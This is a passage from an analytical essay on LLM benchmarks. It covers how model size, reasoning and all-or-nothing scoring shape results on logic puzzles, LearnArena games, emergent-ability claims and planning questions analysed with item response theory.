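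Size still matters, especially among the smallest models. With long reasoning, Qwen3 solved 30.3% of the puzzles at 0.6B, 63.2% at 1.7B and 81.0% at 4B, but going from 4B to 8B added less than 4 percentage points. Without long reasoning, the 8B model did 8.5 points worse than the 4B model. That gap is too large to be chance on 1,000 puzzles, so two models from one family can evidently differ in more than their number of parameters.

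The 0.6B model with reasoning also beat Qwen2.5-72B, which has about 120 times as many parameters and solved 26.6% of the puzzles in the tests by Lin, Le Bras and colleagues. Both papers report 12.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so their set-ups were probably alike. The newer models' scores may have another explanation. Qwen3 was released after the benchmark, so its developers may have trained it on similar puzzles.

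An older result from ScienceWorld supports the same point about training. In 2022, Wang and colleagues compared an agent of 1.5 million parameters, trained through 100,000 steps of interaction with the simulator, with an 11B model trained on science questions and expert demonstrations. The small agent did better, despite having about 7,000 times fewer parameters. The experiment showed the value of practice in the simulator when large models were poor agents. It is weak evidence about today's models, the strongest of which score above 90 out of 100 in ScienceWorld without such practice.

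### The ranking in LearnArena

Hu and colleagues' LearnArena benchmark ranks models by how well they learn. Each model plays eight two-player games against Qwen2.5-32B, with 20 matches per game. Before each match, it receives a rules summary written by its opponent. It also picks three of its earlier matches, gets the opponent's advice on them and analyses them itself.

| Model | Average win rate |
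|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.60 |

Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones have higher win rates. But Qwen3-14B has a higher win rate than the older Qwen2.5-32B (0.60 versus 0.51). Hu and colleagues conclude that improvements in architecture and training matter as well as size.

The conclusion is probably right, but that pair of models is weak evidence for it. With 160 matches per model, the 95% margin on the difference is about 0.11, larger than the 0.09 gap. Models of similar size give better evidence. Qwen3-14B beat Qwen2.5-14B by 0.13, and Qwen3-8B beat Qwen2.5-7B by 0.15. But these gaps could come from newer training, longer reasoning or both, since Qwen3 models can reason at length before they move.

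LearnArena also cannot measure how well a model uses a concept. Models receive the rule summary, the advice and the past matches together, so nobody can tell which of them helped. The ranking includes no matches played without this help, so a high win rate may mean that the model was already good at games. The figures also need checking, because Hu and colleagues give GPT-4o's average as 0.70 in their text and 0.75 in their table, while the eight win rates in the table average 0.77.

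### Larger puzzles against larger models

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues built their puzzles so that they could control the difficulty. Each puzzle has $N$ houses in a row and $M$ attributes, such as the resident's name, drink and hobby. Their program picks a random solution, writes down every clue that is true of it, and removes clues one by one as long as the solution stays unique. The number of ways to fill in the grid is

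$$(N!)^M$$

Three houses with two attributes give 36 possibilities, as in the vet puzzle, while six houses with six attributes give about $10^{17}$. There are 40 puzzles for each of 25 grid sizes, and a model has to fill in the whole grid correctly to solve a puzzle.

| Model | Small (under $10^3$ possibilities) | Medium (under $10^6$) | Large (under $10^{10}$) | Extra-large | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
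| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.8% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% | 78.7% |
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% | 81.0% |

The three Llama models allow a fair comparison by size. A model 50 times larger solved twice as many of the small puzzles and many more of the medium ones, but almost none of the larger ones. The reasoning models did far better on the larger puzzles, although the researchers ran o1 three times and kept its best result, which slightly overstates its performance. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, wrote more than 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per puzzle on average, while GPT-4o wrote about 540 tokens.

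More attempts can also make up for a model's smaller size. GPT-4o-mini solved 20.1% of the puzzles in one attempt, but at least one of 128 attempts was right on 51.2% of them, which beats a single attempt by the larger GPT-4o. This advantage depends on having a way to recognise the right answer. A majority vote among the 128 attempts raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 25.0%.

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues call the decline on larger puzzles the "curse of complexity" and suggest that it reflects inherent limits in current models. In later models, the decline starts at larger puzzles. Qwen3-8B with long reasoning solves 84.8% of the full set, more than o1 did. However, a model in *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), trained with feedback from a logic solver, still failed more of the medium puzzles (11.2%) than the small ones (8.5%), and did much worse on the extra-large ones.

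Most of that model's failures were answers that the paper classes as consistent with the clues but incorrect. Each puzzle has only one solution, so a complete grid that obeyed every clue would be correct. Presumably, then, these answers were incomplete or the check covered only some of the constraints. A consistency check should reject unfinished grids.

The original set may now be too easy for strong models. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) adds 400 larger puzzles, including seven-by-five grids, each with about $3 \times 10^{18}$ possible arrangements.

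### How a score can create a jump

A model that fills in all but one cell of a grid gets no credit in the table above. This kind of scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds with probability 0.80, the whole task succeeds 11% of the time. That rises to 35% at 0.90 per step, 60% at 0.95, and 90% at 0.99.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this effect to question a well-known claim about large models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the probability of getting one step right rises smoothly with the number of parameters $N$:

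$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is a negative constant. If the steps are independent, the probability of getting all $L$ steps right is $p(N)^L$. The table shows an invented model family in which $\alpha$ is $-0.5$ and the 1B model gets 80% of its steps right.

| Model size | One step | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
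| 4B | 89% | 33% | 0.4% |
| 16B | 95% | 57% | 6% |
| 64B | 97% | 76% | 25% |

On 100 tasks of fifty steps each, the 1B and 4B models would probably solve none, the 16B model a few and the 64B model about 25. The ability would seem to appear at 16B, although improvement with size follows the same smooth rule across the whole family.

The same arithmetic can distort the effect of a hint. On a ten-step task, a hint that raises the success rate of each step from 0.80 to 0.83 raises overall success by 5 percentage points, while one that raises it from 0.95 to 0.98 adds 22. Equal help per step would therefore look more than four times as valuable to the stronger model, although both models would gain equally on a score that counts completed steps.

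Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on four GPT-3 models, with problems such as adding two four-digit numbers. When they scored whole answers as right or wrong, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they counted how many tokens differed from the correct answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement with size. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the abilities other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

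### Replies to the metric argument

Schaeffer and colleagues say their results explain some claimed jumps but do not rule out real ones. Their critics argue that the results explain fewer jumps than Schaeffer and colleagues suggest. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object to counting wrong tokens in arithmetic in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. If the correct sum is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one token may be wrong, yet the answer is off by 7,000. A smoother score is useful only if it measures progress towards what the tester cares about.

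Other researchers found jumps that remained when they used smoother scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text. They measured each model's pre-training loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. On two collections of exam questions, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. A smoother score, the probability that the models gave to the correct answer, showed the same threshold.

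Du and colleagues also found that models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well, so a small model trained on more text could match a larger one trained on less. Size is therefore partly a stand-in for how well a model predicts text. The finding covers models straight from pre-training, so it does not explain the large gains from training a model to reason.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) raises the separate problem of luck in training. The study trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size, identical except for their random starting points. Near the size at which an ability appeared, the networks split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, even under a continuous score. The share of successful networks rose smoothly with size. With only one network per size, the ability could have seemed to jump suddenly or rise gently, depending on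 chance. Companies usually release one model of each size, so a difference between a 7B and a 14B model could partly reflect luck in training, and retesting the same models many times cannot remove that uncertainty.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps in performance but not others. It is still unclear which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

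With four sizes and an all-or-nothing score, the games of Hu and colleagues could not have located a threshold, even if one exists.

### Two planning abilities that respond differently to size

A single average can also hide that size improves one skill and not another. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They used ACPBench Hard, the set of 1,040 questions about single steps in planning, with 130 questions of each of eight kinds.

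The models came from three families: Qwen (0.8B to 27B), Google's Gemma 4 (up to 12B) and IBM's Granite 3.3 (2B and 8B). Each model answered directly, then with long written reasoning. Most also worked as agents that could keep notes in files, such as a list of situations already checked.

To find out whether one ability or several explained the results, Huang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. With a single ability, the chance of a correct answer follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the question in place of the opponent:

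$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the ability of model $i$ and $b_j$ the difficulty of question $j$. The version they preferred has two abilities, and a model needs both:

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \times \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2})$$

If a model has a 90% chance of managing one part of a question and a 10% chance of managing the other, it answers correctly 9% of the time, because strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other.

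Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning is judging which single actions are possible now and what each would change. Structural enumeration is working out what can or must happen across all the situations a problem allows. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B on the six kinds of question that best separate the two. In the last two columns, the model either wrote a program to explore the possibilities or received a correct list of what can be reached.

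| Question | Main ability | Long reasoning | Own program | Correct list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every action possible now | Judging actions | 39.2% | 27.7% | 43.8% |
| State what an action changes | Judging actions | 76.2% | 13.1% | 74.6% |
| Find the first step of a plan that fails | Judging actions | 93.1% | 55.4% | 94.6% |
| Name a fact that can never become true | Working out what is reachable | 56.9% | 35.4% | 70.0% |
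| Name an action that can never become possible | Working out what is reachable | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| Name a fact that every successful plan must make true | Working out what is reachable | 53.8% | 22.3% | 52.3% |

One of the other two kinds of question asks for a useful next action, which uses both abilities. The other asks for a shorter version of a plan, which was easy for most models.

Models' ability to judge actions improved with size and with reasoning, but their ability to work out what is reachable barely did. In a regression across all the models, the coefficient for the logarithm of model size was 4.34 for judging actions and 0.07 for reachability. Long reasoning raised the ability to judge actions by 1.81 and lowered the ability to work out reachability by 0.39. Keeping notes in files did not help overall. On 800 questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.8% answering directly, 62.0%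 with long reasoning and 53.6% as an agent with notes.

The statistical evidence for exactly two abilities is weaker than Huang and colleagues' results suggest. They compared versions partly by BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters more heavily as the sample grows, and it slightly favoured two abilities. Their BIC figures imply a sample size of nine, the number of models in that calculation. BIC would favour one ability if the sample were the 27 combinations of model and condition, or the 28,080 separate answers. Other evidence still supports two abilities. The two-ability version correctly predicted 86.1% of held-out answers, compared with 84.7% for the one-ability version. It also scored better on AIC, a similar measure whose penalty for each extra parameter is fixed.

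The questions may partly explain why accuracy changed little with model size. Almost every model failed when asked to name an action that can never become possible, so those questions could not reveal a small improvement. Accuracy on impossible actions was 63.0% when the question needed only a yes or no, compared with 2.8% when the model had to find an action itself. Since guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, a test using only that format would have hidden most of the weakness.

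The comparison between model families is less fair than the one within Qwen3.5 because Qwen3.5 models could write up to 32,768 tokens, while Gemma 4 models were limited to 16,384 and Granite models to 8,192. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently. The lack of larger models is a serious gap, given how much better GPT-5 planned than GPT-4.1.

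Supplying the correct list tested the explanation directly. On the question about facts that can never become true, it raised accuracy by about 15 points for both Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 12B. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a false list lowered Qwen's accuracy by 22.8 points. An incomplete list lowered Qwen's score from 55.4% with no list to 36.9%, perhaps because the model treated the list as complete. The correct list did little for the other two reachability questions, so the explanation is well supported for only one of the three.

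Huang and colleagues also tested a prompt close to a concept hint, which told the model to reason about landmarks (facts that every successful plan must make true), reachability and the whole route to the goal. On the reachability questions, it helped most of the Qwen models but lowered the scores of all three Gemma 4 models. Among the Granite models, it raised the score by 7.2 points at 2B and lowered it by 2.3 at 8B. From the Qwen results alone, a tester might have concluded that naming the concepts helps, and from the Granite results alone, that it helps small models and harms larger ones.
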